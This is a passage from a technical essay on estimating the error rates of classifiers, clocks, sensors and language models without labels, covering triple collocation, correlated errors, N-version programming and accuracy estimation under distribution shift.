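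Parke and colleagues also calculated how much noise to expect from known physical causes. Over half a second, they measured 12 parts in $10^{17}$, close to the 11 they could account for. Over the longer periods, they measured 4 parts, above the lower limit of 2.5 expected from heat in the mirrors. An estimate below that limit would have suggested that shared errors were cancelling. This check is possible only when someone understands the sources of error well enough to calculate a minimum.

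Independence is much harder to arrange for clocks that take their time from navigation satellites. Lau, Pollarolo and Mena-Parra (2026), in *SimpleClock*, built three such clocks for use with telescopes. An error in a satellite's own clock or a delay in the atmosphere could affect all three, so the researchers made two of the clocks ignore some satellites, until each shared fewer than about half of its satellites with the other.

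In the most precise satellite mode, the clocks' timing wandered by 379 trillionths of a second over 1,000 seconds with these restrictions and by 134 trillionths without them. The unrestricted clocks may have been better because they used more satellites, but they may also have looked better because they shared more errors. Lau and colleagues say that the comparison can't separate the two effects, and that finding errors common to all three clocks would require an outside reference.

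They could at least rule out a problem with the measuring equipment. They fed the signal from one clock into two input channels, so any difference between the channels had to come from the equipment. Over 1,000 seconds, the noise from the equipment was hundreds of times smaller than the variation between the clocks.

### Triple collocation

Earth scientists use the same idea under the name triple collocation. Stoffelen (1998) introduced it in *Towards the True Near-Surface Wind Speed* to measure errors in satellite wind observations by comparing them with ocean buoys and a weather model. For three systems $S$, $A$ and $R$, the estimated variance of $S$'s errors is the average of $(S-A)(S-R)$, which is algebraically the same as the formula for clocks. The method also estimates how the systems are scaled relative to one another, so researchers can, for example, correct a satellite that reports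 every wind speed as 10% too high before estimating its error variance.

A recent application tested a deep-learning system that estimates wind by tracking clouds and water vapour across satellite images. Vandal, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling deep optical flow stereo methods to retrieve dense three-dimensional wind fields*, compared it with the wind product of the US weather agency NOAA and with weather balloons. These are the estimated errors for four kinds of satellite image, in metres per second:

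| Wavelength | Deep-learning system | NOAA product |
|---|---|---|
| 6.2 μm (water vapour) | 3.31 | 3.76 |
| 6.9 μm (water vapour) | 4.82 | 5.17 |
| 7.3 μm (water vapour) | 4.77 | 5.28 |
| 11.2 μm (infrared window) | 4.17 | 3.04 |

Both satellite methods follow the same features in the same images, so they can share errors that the balloons don't have. Vandal and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the error estimates too low for the satellite methods and too high for the balloons. The balloons' estimated errors were 3.7 to 4.9 metres per second, far more than their instruments should produce.

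The figures in the table are therefore lower limits. At 6.2 μm, the deep-learning system differed from the balloons by 5.58 metres per second, which would all be its own error if the balloons were perfect. If its errors are unrelated to the balloons', its true error is between about 3.3 and 5.6 metres per second.

The ranking is more reliable than the figures, because an error that both satellite methods share lowers both estimates equally. The ranking could still be wrong, because the deep-learning system learned from balloon measurements made in other months. If it picked up some of the balloons' systematic errors, the calculation would make it look too accurate relative to the NOAA product. For a similar reason, Vandal and colleagues left out ERA5, a widely used reconstruction of past weather. ERA5 takes in both balloon and satellite winds, so its close agreement with the balloons was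 partly due to shared data.

They also replaced any negative variance with zero, reasoning that it came from having few samples. Lau and colleagues left gaps in their graphs instead, which seems better because readers can see that the calculation failed, rather than mistaking a zero for a measurement of no error.

Several groups have tested how far the errors in such data are uncorrelated. In *Evaluation Of Assumptions In Soil Moisture Triple Collocation Analysis*, Yilmaz and Crow (2014) compared two kinds of satellite measurement and a computer model in four river basins with many ground instruments. They found that shared errors made up a significant part of the variation, so triple collocation generally underestimated the true errors.

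In *The Impact on Triple/N-Way Collocation-Based Validation of Remote Sensing Products*, Balasubramaniam and Ruf (2025) examined about two million cases in which three satellite instruments and ERA5 had estimated the wind at the same place and time. The instruments work on different physical principles, yet their differences from ERA5 were correlated. Some of that correlation is automatic, because any error in ERA5 appears in all three differences. But the systems are also linked, because ERA5 takes in data from two of the instruments and the makers of the third calibrated it against ERA5.

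Balasubramaniam and Ruf then simulated wind measurements with known errors to see which assumptions matter most. The statistical distribution of the true winds made little difference. If the system used as the reference was wrongly scaled by 20%, the error estimates were off by about 20%. Correlation between the errors of the other two systems was more serious, because it made the method underestimate those errors, and the calculation failed beyond a correlation of about 30%. That threshold depends on the sensors. In the three-sensor example, the estimate for sensor 1 reached zero at 50%. The simulator can also supply corrections, but an engineer can correct for correlated errors only by already knowing how strong the correlation is, which can't be determined from the differences between three systems.

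## When errors are shared

Shared errors sometimes produce impossible estimates, which warn the engineer, but one simple kind produces perfectly consistent estimates that are far too optimistic.

### A trap that fools every classifier

Suppose that 5% of items contain a trap that makes the wrong label look right to every classifier, as a photograph of a husky might look like a wolf. Otherwise the classifiers err independently, and each gives the label an item appears to have 95% of the time. A classifier is wrong if it falls for a trap or misreads an ordinary item, so its true error rate is

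$$0.05 \times 0.95 + 0.95 \times 0.05 = 0.095.$$

In a batch of 40,000 items, let 32,000 look like *a* and 8,000 look like *b*, with traps making up 5% of each group. Three classifiers would then produce these votes:

| Votes | Items |
|---|---|
| All *a* | 27,437 |
| Two *a*, one *b* | 4,389 (1,463 for each pattern) |
| One *a*, two *b* | 1,311 (437 for each pattern) |
| All *b* | 6,863 |

The three-classifier formula gives the same results for every classifier:

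| | Estimate | Truth |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence of *a* | 80% | 77% |
| Accuracy on *a* | 95% | 93.8% |
| Accuracy on *b* | 95% | 79.3% |
| Error rate | 5% | 9.5% |

The method correctly estimates how often the classifiers misread an item's appearance, but the engineer wanted to know how often they get the true label wrong. If traps made up 20% of the items instead of 5%, the votes and the estimates would be the same, but the true error rate would be 23%.

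Adding classifiers of the same kind doesn't help. Four classifiers form four trios and ten form 120, but every trio gives the same figures, and those figures are all possible. Corrada-Emmanuel proved a stricter test: if the square root in the formula is irrational, the errors in the batch were not independent. The example passes this test too, because its square root is exactly 0.11664, which is rational.

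An engineer could detect the problem with a few true labels, especially for items on which the classifiers agree. All three give the same answer on 34,300 items. About 5 of those answers would be wrong if their errors were independent, but about 1,720 are wrong if the traps are spread evenly across the voting patterns. In a random sample of 100 unanimous answers, the engineer would therefore find about five errors in the second case and probably none in the first, provided the traps don't fool the engineer too.

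### When every trio agrees

In the advertising test described earlier, Corrada-Emmanuel and colleagues took the agreement between four trios of identity systems as evidence of independent errors. In *Independence Tests Without Ground Truth for Noisy Learners*, Corrada-Emmanuel, Pantridge and colleagues (2020) stated but could not prove the conjecture behind this inference: if all four trios of four two-label classifiers give consistent estimates of the prevalence and of every label accuracy, then the error correlations within every pair and every trio are exactly zero in that sample.

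The conjecture is false as worded, and the paper's own theorem about independent classifiers gives a short proof. If four classifiers err exactly independently on a batch and the true label of one item is then changed, the votes stay the same, so the trios still agree. If the errors were still independent, the theorem would require the true prevalence to be one of the formula's two solutions. But the prevalence has moved by one item, so it no longer matches the first solution and could match the mirror image only by coincidence. Except in that case, the errors must now be correlated.

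Changing one label creates only a tiny correlation, but a trap can create a large one. In the batch of 40,000, the correlation between any two classifiers' errors on true *b*'s is 0.71. Agreement between trios is therefore evidence that the votes could have come from independent classifiers under some answer key, not necessarily the true one.

For numerical predictors, Corrada-Emmanuel and colleagues did work out when the trios agree. If $C_{ij}$ is the covariance of the errors of predictors $i$ and $j$, the four trios give the same variances only when

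$$C_{12} + C_{34} = C_{13} + C_{24} = C_{14} + C_{23}.$$

This holds when every covariance is zero, but also when they all have the same nonzero value. The second case is easy to produce, although the paper calls it "an unlikely balance point". If sunlight makes four thermometers read too high by the same varying amount, every pair will have the same error covariance.

The published figures from the advertising test are consistent with a shared error. Suppose that a tenth of the records that looked new to all the systems really belonged to returning users. About 72% of users would then be new, but the estimates from all four trios would still be about 80%. Even a system that the method rated as perfect would fail to recognise 8 of every 28 returning users.

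#### Four spam filters

The 2020 paper on independence tests also includes an experiment with known labels, in which four classifiers sorted 4,141 emails into spam and legitimate mail. The researchers tried to keep the errors independent by giving each classifier a different algorithm and its own ten features. They published the vote counts for each true label, which give an average correlation of about 0.3 between two classifiers' errors on spam.

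Each filter belongs to three of the four trios, so the three-classifier formula gives three estimates of its accuracy on spam:

| Filter | Three estimates | True accuracy on spam |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 92% to 98% | 73% |
| Support vector machine | 48% to 55% | 34% |
| Decision tree | 79% to 82% | 65% |
| Naive Bayes | 72% to 86% | 52% |

All the estimates are possible values, but each is at least 14 percentage points too high. The trios' estimates of the share of spam ranged from 23% to 28%, but the true share was 39%. Presumably some spam looked like ordinary mail regardless of which features a filter used.

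Corrada-Emmanuel and colleagues use this experiment to show that the method can work well for one label and fail for the other. The estimates for legitimate mail, where the correlations were small, were within 8 points of the truth. They also hoped that disagreements between trios would indicate how strongly errors were correlated, but for spam, the three estimates for each filter were closer to one another than to the true figure. An engineer who treated their spread as a margin of error would have been wrong about all four filters.

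On the artificial benchmark twonorm, errors were nearly uncorrelated, and the trios' estimates were close to the truth and within about one percentage point of one another. Disagreement between trios is therefore a reason to distrust their estimates, but agreement is only weak evidence that the estimates are right.

### Searching for independent trios

In 2023 Corrada-Emmanuel trained many trios of classifiers and discarded those whose errors seemed too strongly correlated. He used the twonorm, mushroom and adult datasets. Each classifier in a trio learned from 200 items and used three features that the other two didn't. He divided the features in 300 different ways, and trained and tested a trio ten times for each.

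He rejected a trio if the equations had no solution, or if the solution contained imaginary numbers or values outside 0% to 100%. Trios with plausible estimates were harder to find in the mushroom dataset than in the other two. He warns that passing this test does not guarantee even roughly accurate estimates.

Two trios of classifiers in *The logic of NTQR evaluations of noisy AI agents* illustrate the problem. Both classified 1,000 records from the adult dataset, of which 400 were truly *a*. The evaluation of the first trio gave an imaginary prevalence, so an engineer would have rejected it. The evaluation of the second gave only possible values, but it put the number of *a*'s at 211 instead of 400, and one classifier's accuracy on *a* at 80% instead of 56%. The paper presents this second evaluation as a success because its estimates of the classifiers' performance were better than those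 from majority voting, but on label *a* majority voting was closer for two of the three classifiers.

Corrada-Emmanuel then added a geometric test. For any set of classifiers, however correlated, the true prevalence and accuracies lie on a surface that the engineer can calculate from the votes. If $f_{i,a}$ and $f_{i,b}$ are classifier $i$'s shares of *a* and *b* answers, the surface satisfies

$$p(A_i - f_{i,a}) = (1-p)(B_i - f_{i,b}).$$

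He trained trios on 100 divisions of the features and measured how far each trio's estimate was from this surface. He expected estimates from more strongly correlated trios to be further away, but he calls the trend in his results "suggestive but not conclusive".

The algebra suggests that this test can't work. The equation for the surface follows from each classifier's total number of *a* and *b* answers, and the independent solution always reproduces those totals. That solution should therefore lie exactly on the surface, however correlated the errors are. In the trap example, both the estimates and the true values satisfy the equation. Corrada-Emmanuel reports small distances and says he confirmed a few with exact arithmetic, but it is unclear what the distances measure.

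He concedes that such exhaustive searches are hardly practical for monitoring. They also select trios that give plausible answers, and those trios may not be independent.

### Blind spots

Even a small correlation can cause a large error in the estimated prevalence near the blind spots mentioned earlier, where a classifier's $u_i = A_i + B_i - 1$ is zero. Corrada-Emmanuel found that, for small correlations, this error is proportional to the correlation divided by one of the $u_i$.

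The earlier batch of 1,000 items, in which the three classifiers had error rates of 12%, 14% and 22%, shows how large the effect can be. Suppose that among items with each true label, classifiers 1 and 3 are both wrong half a percentage point more often than they would be if their errors were independent. The table shows how the estimated error rate of classifier 1 changes if we replace classifier 3 with one barely better than chance.

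| Classifier 3 | $u_3$ | Estimated error rate of classifier 1 (true rate 12%) |
|---|---|---|
| 80% accurate on *a*, 70% on *b* | 0.50 | 11.1% |
| 55% accurate on *a*, 50% on *b* | 0.05 | 3.7% |

This happens because the formula attributes all the covariance between the classifiers' votes to the true labels. With the better classifier 3, the true labels produce a covariance of 0.056 between its votes and those of classifier 1, and the shared errors add only 0.005. With the weaker one, the true labels produce 0.0056, so the shared errors nearly double the total. This excess makes the formula's estimate of classifier 1's accuracy very high.

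An engineer can often recognise a nearly useless classifier by its small covariances with all the others and leave it out, but the trap is harder to avoid. Corrada-Emmanuel acknowledges in the supplement that plausible estimates don't guarantee independence, but says the exceptions occur at blind spots and expects them to be rare. In the trap example, $u$ is about 0.73 for every classifier, so the estimates can be badly wrong far from any blind spot.

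### Can engineers make errors independent?

Aircraft and power stations use redundant hardware because parts that wear out tend to fail at different times. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* points out that this reasoning doesn't carry over directly to software, whose failures come from design faults. It therefore treats whether these failures are independent as a question for experiment.

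In N-version programming, several teams each write a program from the same specification, and the computer takes a majority vote of the results. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether programs written independently also fail independently, using 27 versions of one program written by programmers at two universities. *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) reports that the individual versions were extremely reliable, but that the number of inputs on which more than one version failed was substantially higher than expected.

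The standard explanation, due to Eckhardt and Lee, is that some inputs are harder than others. Let $\theta$ be the probability that a newly written version fails on a particular input. Even if the teams never communicate, the probability that two versions both fail on a random input is

$$E[\theta^2] = (E[\theta])^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\theta).$$

The first term on the right is the joint failure rate if the versions fail independently. The second is zero only if all inputs are equally hard. Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, and each version fails on a tenth of those and never on the others. Each version then fails on one input in 1,000, so if failures were independent, both would fail on one input in a million. The actual rate is one in 10,000, a hundred times higher.

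The same formula applies to the trap. Each classifier has a 95% chance of being wrong about a trapped item and a 5% chance of being wrong about any other. Two classifiers are therefore both wrong on 4.75% of items, about five times the 0.9% obtained by multiplying their error rates.

Using more classifiers can reveal items that are merely confusing, because these items split the classifiers' votes. Items that mislead every classifier do not cause such splits. Suppose the difficult 5% of items made each classifier guess at random instead of misleading it. Each classifier's error rate would be 7.25%. If ten such classifiers erred independently, they would split five against five on about 3 items in 10,000. The confusing items would raise that to about 124 in 10,000, which an engineer would notice.

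Using different methods can help if they find different inputs hard. If two kinds of system have failure probabilities $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ on an input, the probability that both fail is

$$E[\theta_1\theta_2] = E[\theta_1]E[\theta_2] + \mathrm{Cov}(\theta_1,\theta_2).$$

The covariance can be zero or negative. For example, fog might blind a camera but not a radar, while a plastic barrier might be visible to the camera but not the radar. The spam filters show that using different algorithms and separate features doesn't guarantee zero or negative covariance. An engineer needs a physical or logical reason to believe that what misleads one system won't mislead the other.

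Testing can give that belief some support, but not enough when failures must be extremely rare. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* argues that experiments can't justify the independence assumption at such low failure rates, and that subjective arguments for it are too weak to replace experiments. Showing with 95% confidence that two programs fail together less than once in a billion runs would take about three billion runs without a joint failure.

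Redundancy can still be useful when errors are shared. In the example with hard inputs, two versions failed together a tenth as often as one version failed alone. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, which answers supporters of N-version programming, describes the experiment as a test of one aspect of the technique, the statistical independence of failures. Shared errors are a much stronger argument against assuming independence to calculate an error rate than against redundancy itself, because the calculation depends on how often the versions fail together.

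Interest in N-version programming has revived because language models make it cheap to write many versions of a program, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). Cost used to be a major obstacle. The versions are not necessarily independent, though, because a model that writes all of them may misread an ambiguous specification the same way each time.

### How often language models share errors

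Language models can get the same questions wrong, and they can also choose the same wrong answer. When a question has only two possible answers, models that get it wrong must all choose the same one. When there are more, a shared wrong answer is particularly damaging because it looks like a confident consensus.

*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 37 models on more than 12,000 problems from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam. All 37 were wrong on 160 problems, each with ten possible answers. If the models had chosen among the wrong answers at random, about 23% of them should have picked the most popular one. The actual share varied across the problems, roughly evenly between 23% and 100%. Some of the unanimous "errors" may be mistakes in the answer key, but these seem unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

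Models from different developers can still make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared hundreds of models on public benchmarks. Two related models from Meta gave the same answer on 97% of the questions that both got wrong. A Google model and one from the company Writer did so on 99.87%, although they had no publicly stated connection. Both were wrong on about 22% of all the questions, so comparing their answers would have missed nearly all of those errors.

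The same study found that more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, so label-free estimates could become less reliable as models improve. In the trap example, suppose better classifiers misread only 1% of appearances instead of 5%, but still get the same traps wrong. Their true error rate would drop from 9.5% to 5.9%, while the estimate would drop from 5% to 1%, or from about half the true rate to about a sixth.

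More recent results suggest that the problem persists. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models answered a question wrongly, an average of 87% of them chose the same wrong option. A majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. With independent errors, a majority vote of 15 models that were each right only 70% of the time would have been right about 95% of the time.

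At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions. The study concludes that no unsupervised way of combining the answers can recover that knowledge, but testing majority voting isn't enough to establish this. The weighted vote of nine small models described earlier was two percentage points better than its best member, though no weighting can help when every model ranks the same wrong answer first.

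The study's other recommendation, to ground answers in outside information, is more promising for both measuring and reducing errors. A checker that looks up the relevant statute can still make mistakes, but it should be less likely to make the same ones as a model answering from memory. An engineer could test this by having a lawyer check a sample of the questions on which the model and the checker agree.

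## Estimating accuracy after conditions change, from older labels

Engineers can use old labels to find mistakes that every system makes, which they can't find by checking whether the systems agree. But those labels come from earlier conditions. To use them to estimate accuracy on a new, unlabelled batch, an engineer has to assume that something has stayed the same, and the main methods differ in what that is.

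| Method | What it carries over from the old data |
|---|---|
| Reweighting | The error rate on each kind of input |
| Label-shift correction | The classifier's accuracy on each true label |
| Average confidence | How often answers with a given confidence are right |
| Retrained copies | How closely the copies' votes match the chance of each label |
| Regression | How accuracy falls as data move away from the training data |
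| Disagreement bounds | The old error rate, plus an allowance for how much worse it could have become |

### Reweighting old errors

Suppose a camera system is wrong on 2% of daytime images and 10% of night images. When night images made up a tenth of its work, its error rate was 2.8%. If they now make up half, reweighting gives

$$0.5 \times 0.02 + 0.5 \times 0.10 = 0.06.$$

The engineer needs the new images, but not their labels, to count how many were taken at night. The estimate of 6% is right if the error rate on each kind of image is unchanged. If the night error rate has doubled to 20%, perhaps because a lamp has failed, the true overall error rate is 11%, but the estimate stays at 6%.

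Most inputs have too many features to sort into two kinds, so engineers usually train a second classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. In the example, 100 of the 1,000 old images and 500 of the 1,000 new images were taken at night. A night image is five times as likely to be new as old, so each old night image gets a weight of 5. Each old daytime image gets 500/900, or about 0.56. The estimated error rate is the weighted share of old images that the system got wrong.

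Large weights make the estimate less precise. Half the total weight is now on 100 old night images, 10 of which the system got wrong, so sampling error alone gives the 6% estimate a margin of about 3 percentage points either way. If the old data contained no night images, reweighting could not correct for the change.

The old labels may also be unrepresentative. Suppose staff had labelled only the clearest night images, on which the system was wrong 4% of the time. Reweighting would then give an estimated error rate of 3% instead of 6%. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) addresses this combination of changed inputs and selective labelling, and notes that the missing labels can be mistaken for a change in the relation between inputs and labels. Its framework covers selection that depends on recorded features, so in this example the clarity of each image would need to have been recorded.

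Reweighting can make an accuracy estimate worse when the recorded data change but the behaviour they describe doesn't. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, using a model that predicts which customers will cancel a music-streaming subscription. They simulated a real increase in inactive customers and, separately, a data pipeline fault that set the recorded activity of half the customers to zero. The table shows the average error in the estimated F1 score, a measure from 0 to 1 that falls when the model raises false alarms or misses cancellations. Optimal transport, the method in the last column, pairs each new record with an old one and uses the old record's label, which assumes that the records have changed but the outcomes haven't.

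| What changed | Assuming no change | Reweighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers' behaviour | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Recorded activity | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

After the pipeline fault, many customers with a recorded activity of zero were still active. Reweighting treated them like the truly inactive customers in the old data, who were more likely to cancel. When both changes happened together, both methods did worse than assuming that nothing had changed.

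Leest and colleagues propose reproducing the new data's fault in the old labelled records, running the model on them, and then reweighting by features that the fault didn't affect. On the subscription data with missing values, the average error in estimated accuracy was 3.0 percentage points, compared with 4.9 for reweighting alone and 13.5 for assuming no change. The conditions were favourable because the researchers inserted the faults themselves and specified which ones had occurred when they applied the method.

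They also simulated twelve weeks of deployment in which labels arrived 37 days late. Their method missed a sharp fall in performance in week 8. The inserted faults hadn't caused the fall. The cancellation rate had nearly doubled since the week before, but nobody knows why. An engineer relying on the estimate wouldn't have learned of the fall for more than a month.

### When only the prevalences change

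Under label shift, the old label accuracies $A$ and $B$ still hold, so an engineer who knows them can solve the equation for the share of *a* answers, $f_a$, to find the new prevalence:

$$p = \frac{f_a - (1-B)}{A + B - 1}.$$

The classifier in the first example was 80% accurate on *a* and 90% accurate on *b* in the old data. If it answers *a* on 45% of a new batch, the prevalence of *a* is (0.45 − 0.10)/(0.80 − 0.10), or 50%, and the error rate is 15%. With more than two labels, there is one such equation for each label, and the engineer needs to know how often the classifier gave each wrong answer in the old data.

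Sometimes an impossible result shows that the assumption is false. A classifier with these accuracies should answer *a* on 10% to 80% of items, whatever the prevalence. If it answers *a* on only 5%, the formula gives a prevalence of −7%. But most failures will produce a believable figure. If the share of *a* answers rises to 35% because accuracy on *b* has dropped, as in an earlier example, the formula treats the increase as a rise in prevalence and gives an error rate of about 14%, when the true rate is 23%.

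The calculation is also unreliable for poor classifiers, because it divides by $A + B - 1$, which is small for them. If that number is 0.05 instead of 0.70, a chance change of one percentage point in the share of *a* answers moves the estimated prevalence by 20 percentage points.

Prevalences and inputs can change together. *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (2022) allows the labels and a few features to change jointly, and proves that the error rate can be identifiable if the remaining features keep their old relation to the labels and the changed features. Assuming that only a few features have changed also helps with ordinary reweighting, because there is less to estimate. When this assumption held and the model was linear, the method introduced in *Entropic Projection Alignment* (2026) had the lowest estimation errors of those compared.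 Engineers most need the estimate when performance has changed a lot, and the other methods did worst in those cases.

### Confidence scores

If answers given with 80% confidence are still right 80% of the time on the new batch, and likewise for every other level of confidence, then the average confidence is an unbiased estimate of accuracy, even if everything else about the data has changed. Kivimäki, Nurminen and colleagues (2025) prove this in *Confidence-based Estimators for Predictive Performance in Model Monitoring* and show how to calculate a margin of error.

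Garg and colleagues use confidence differently in the method mentioned earlier, which they call average thresholded confidence, or ATC:

1. Run the classifier on old labelled items that it did not learn from, and find its error rate.
2. Choose a threshold so that the share of these items with confidence below it equals the error rate.
3. Run the classifier on the new batch.
4. Report the share of new items below the same threshold as the new error rate.

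(They also tried a version that replaces the confidence in the chosen label with a measure of how spread out the scores are across all the labels.)

The two methods can give very different estimates. In this example, a classifier assigns each answer one of three confidence scores. The last two columns show the errors in two scenarios for the new batch.

| Confidence | Old items | Old errors | New items | New errors if still calibrated | New errors if overconfident |
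|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 700 | 14 | 400 | 8 | 12 |
| 80% | 200 | 40 | 300 | 60 | 78 |
| 54% | 100 | 46 | 300 | 138 | 210 |
| Total | 1,000 | 100 | 1,000 | 206 | 300 |

The old error rate is 10%, so the ATC threshold falls just above the lowest group. On the new batch, ATC gives an error rate of 30%, and average confidence gives 20.6%. The scores are the same in both scenarios, but average confidence is right in the first and ATC is right in the second. The margin of error for average confidence, about 18% to 23%, excludes the true rate in the second scenario because it allows only for chance, not for a loss of calibration.

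In the old data, 54 answers below ATC's threshold were right and 54 above it were wrong, so the two kinds of mistake cancelled out. ATC relies on them continuing to cancel out after conditions change. There is no general reason why they should, and Garg and colleagues report as an empirical finding that one threshold works for many different changes.

Each method does well in tests that suit its assumption. Kivimäki and colleagues generated confidence scores and randomly marked each answer right with a probability equal to its score, so the scores were calibrated by construction. As they reduced the share of high-confidence answers, accuracy fell from 89.7% to 83.8%. Average confidence followed it closely, while ATC increasingly underestimated it. The published settings imply a final ATC estimate of about 80.5%. Garg and colleagues tested neural networks, which are seldom calibrated on unfamiliar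 data, and ATC was clearly better than average confidence.

Another variant, Guillory and colleagues' difference of confidences (2021), subtracts the fall in average confidence from the old accuracy. This corrects for a model that is overconfident by a constant amount. It beats plain average confidence as long as the model remains overconfident, or remains underconfident, by more than half as much as before. For example, if a model is overconfident by 5 percentage points on old data and 4 on new, average confidence is off by 4 points and the difference of confidences by only 1. Kivimäki and colleagues write that the method can beat average confidence only if the model's overconfidence or underconfidence gets worse, but this example shows that their condition is too strict.

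#### Recalibrating for the new batch

Scores that are calibrated overall may not be calibrated for each label. Suppose a program gives every answer 90% confidence, and is right on 92% of its 900 "healthy" answers and 72% of its 100 "cancer" answers. That averages 90%, but if "cancer" makes up half of the program's answers in the next batch, its accuracy will be about 82%. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026) therefore calibrates the scores class by class, which improves the estimates, especially when some classes were rare in training. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) similarly makes a separate estimate for each of a safety classifier's verdicts, and notes that the estimates hold only while the scores are calibrated to current traffic.

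*Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels* (Białek, Kivimäki and colleagues, 2024) combines reweighting with calibration in a method called PAPE, which weights the old labelled items to resemble the new batch and then uses them to calibrate the scores. The paper proves that the estimated accuracy is off by at most the average calibration error on the new batch. In the overconfident scenario above, that calibration error is 9.4 percentage points, exactly the gap between average confidence and true accuracy. But an engineer can't use this bound to quantify the risk, because measuring calibration on the new batch requires labels.

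Białek and colleagues tested PAPE on five prediction tasks based on US census data, such as predicting a person's income bracket. They trained models on data from 2015, used labels from 2016 to set up the estimates, and then estimated performance in 2017 and 2018 in batches of 2,000 people. After excluding unsuitable cases, they had 959 combinations of model and data. The table gives the average estimation errors in standard errors. One standard error is how much performance typically varies by chance from batch to batch, or about 0.9 percentage points of accuracy for a model that is 80% accurate.

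| Method | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| PAPE | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| Reweighting | 1.04 | 1.07 |
| Calibrated confidence | 1.08 | 1.03 |
| Difference of confidences | 1.13 | 2.56 |
| ATC | 1.58 | 2.97 |
| Assuming no change | 1.62 | 2.53 |

PAPE's estimates of accuracy are about as good as one could expect. Even someone who knew each model's long-run accuracy exactly would be off by about 0.8 standard errors, because accuracy varies from batch to batch. However, the test was fairly easy, since assuming no change would have been off by only about 1.4 percentage points for a model with 80% accuracy. The three best methods differed by about 0.1 percentage points, though PAPE's lead was larger when performance had changed a lot. ATC, which did very well on images and text, was barely better than assuming no change.

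PAPE fails if the relation between inputs and labels changes or if the new inputs lie outside the range of the old ones. It works best with few features, because the weights are hard to estimate when there are many. Solozobov notes that confidence-based estimates in general fail when the relation between inputs and labels changes, because a model can remain confident in predictions that have become wrong. For example, a fraud model will still give high confidence that a pattern of payments is honest after that pattern has become a sign of fraud.

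#### Confident in too few labels

A failing classifier may also give nearly every input the same few labels, with high confidence. In *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals*, Deng, Tu and colleagues (2025) therefore measure both how confident a classifier is and how evenly it uses its labels. Their preferred score, the nuclear norm, combines the two by summing the singular values of the table of confidence scores. With ten labels, the score is 1 if the classifier is certain of every answer and uses all the labels equally, about 0.32 if it is certain but always gives the same label, and 0.1 if it gives every label the same probability for every input.

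In Deng and colleagues' comparison, scores that combined the two properties generally followed accuracy most closely. ATC and the difference of confidences did well on two standard image benchmarks, but for some types of network they did less well on bird species and on images with altered camera views. The nuclear norm also implicitly assumes that the true labels are spread fairly evenly. If all the items in a batch are of one kind, even a perfect classifier scores only 0.32. Deng and colleagues found that the score tolerated moderate imbalance, but they acknowledge that severe imbalance can be a problem. Converting the score into an accuracy estimate also requires data sets with known labels.

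### Retrained copies that disagree

The rate at which two retrained copies of a neural network disagree is often close to each copy's error rate. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) proved in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement* that this follows if the copies are calibrated as a group, meaning, for example, that on inputs where 80% of copies would answer *a*, the true label is *a* 80% of the time.

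The proof is short for two labels, *a* and *b*. Among items for which a share $q$ of copies would answer *a*, two randomly chosen copies disagree with probability $2q(1-q)$, since one must answer *a* and the other *b*. If the group is calibrated, a share $q$ of these items are truly *a*, so the true label behaves like the answer of one more copy. A random copy is wrong if it answers *a* and the truth is *b*, or the reverse, which also has probability $2q(1-q)$.

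Disagreement no longer matches the error rate if the group becomes overconfident. With $q$ = 80%, two copies disagree on 32% of the items. If only 60% of the items are truly *a*, the error rate is 44%, but the disagreement is still 32%. Retrained copies are particularly at risk of this overconfidence because they learned from the same data and may all rely on the same misleading feature.

In Jiang and colleagues' tests on ordinary new images, the error rate was usually between 1 and 1.3 times the rate at which copies trained on the same data disagreed. They also tested networks on four styles of picture: photographs, art, cartoons and sketches. For networks pretrained on a large image collection, the two rates were close for nine of the twelve changes of style. The exceptions were the changes from photographs to cartoons, photographs to sketches, and sketches to photographs.

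Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, object that calibration can deteriorate as disagreement increases, so the theory may fail when the estimate matters most. Checking calibration on new data requires labels, and an engineer with labels could measure the error rate directly. The objection is consistent with the good results that Jiang and colleagues observed, but it means the proof gives no extra reason to trust the method on unfamiliar kinds of data.

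Baek and colleagues' "agreement-on-the-line" (2022) relies on a pattern across many models instead of on calibration. On some benchmarks, models' accuracies on new data are a linear function of their accuracies on old data. Baek and colleagues found that in those cases the agreement between pairs of models follows almost the same line, which an engineer can draw without labels. Suppose one pair of models agrees on 90% of old items and 75% of new ones, and another pair on 80% and 60%. Agreement on new data is then 1.5 times agreement on old data, minus 60 points. By the same line, a model with 88% accuracy on old data should have 72% on new data. (The actual method rescales the percentages first.)

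A useful line is harder to get from foundation models, the large pretrained models that developers adapt to particular tasks, because adapted copies of one model can be very alike. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) found that the pattern appeared reliably when the copies' final layers started from different random values, or when several foundation models with different pretraining were used. Varying the order or selection of the training data did not reliably produce it. The engineer therefore has to create the right kind of variety among the models, and still has to assume that accuracy and agreement follow the same line.

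### Learning how accuracy falls

Deng and Zheng's AutoEval (2021) learns from examples how a classifier's accuracy responds to changes in the data. The engineer alters a labelled set of images in many ways that leave the labels unchanged, such as rotating the images or replacing their backgrounds. For each altered set, the engineer measures the classifier's accuracy and the distance between its internal representations of the altered images and of the training data. A regression fitted to these pairs can then estimate accuracy on a new, unlabelled batch from that batch's distance to the training data.

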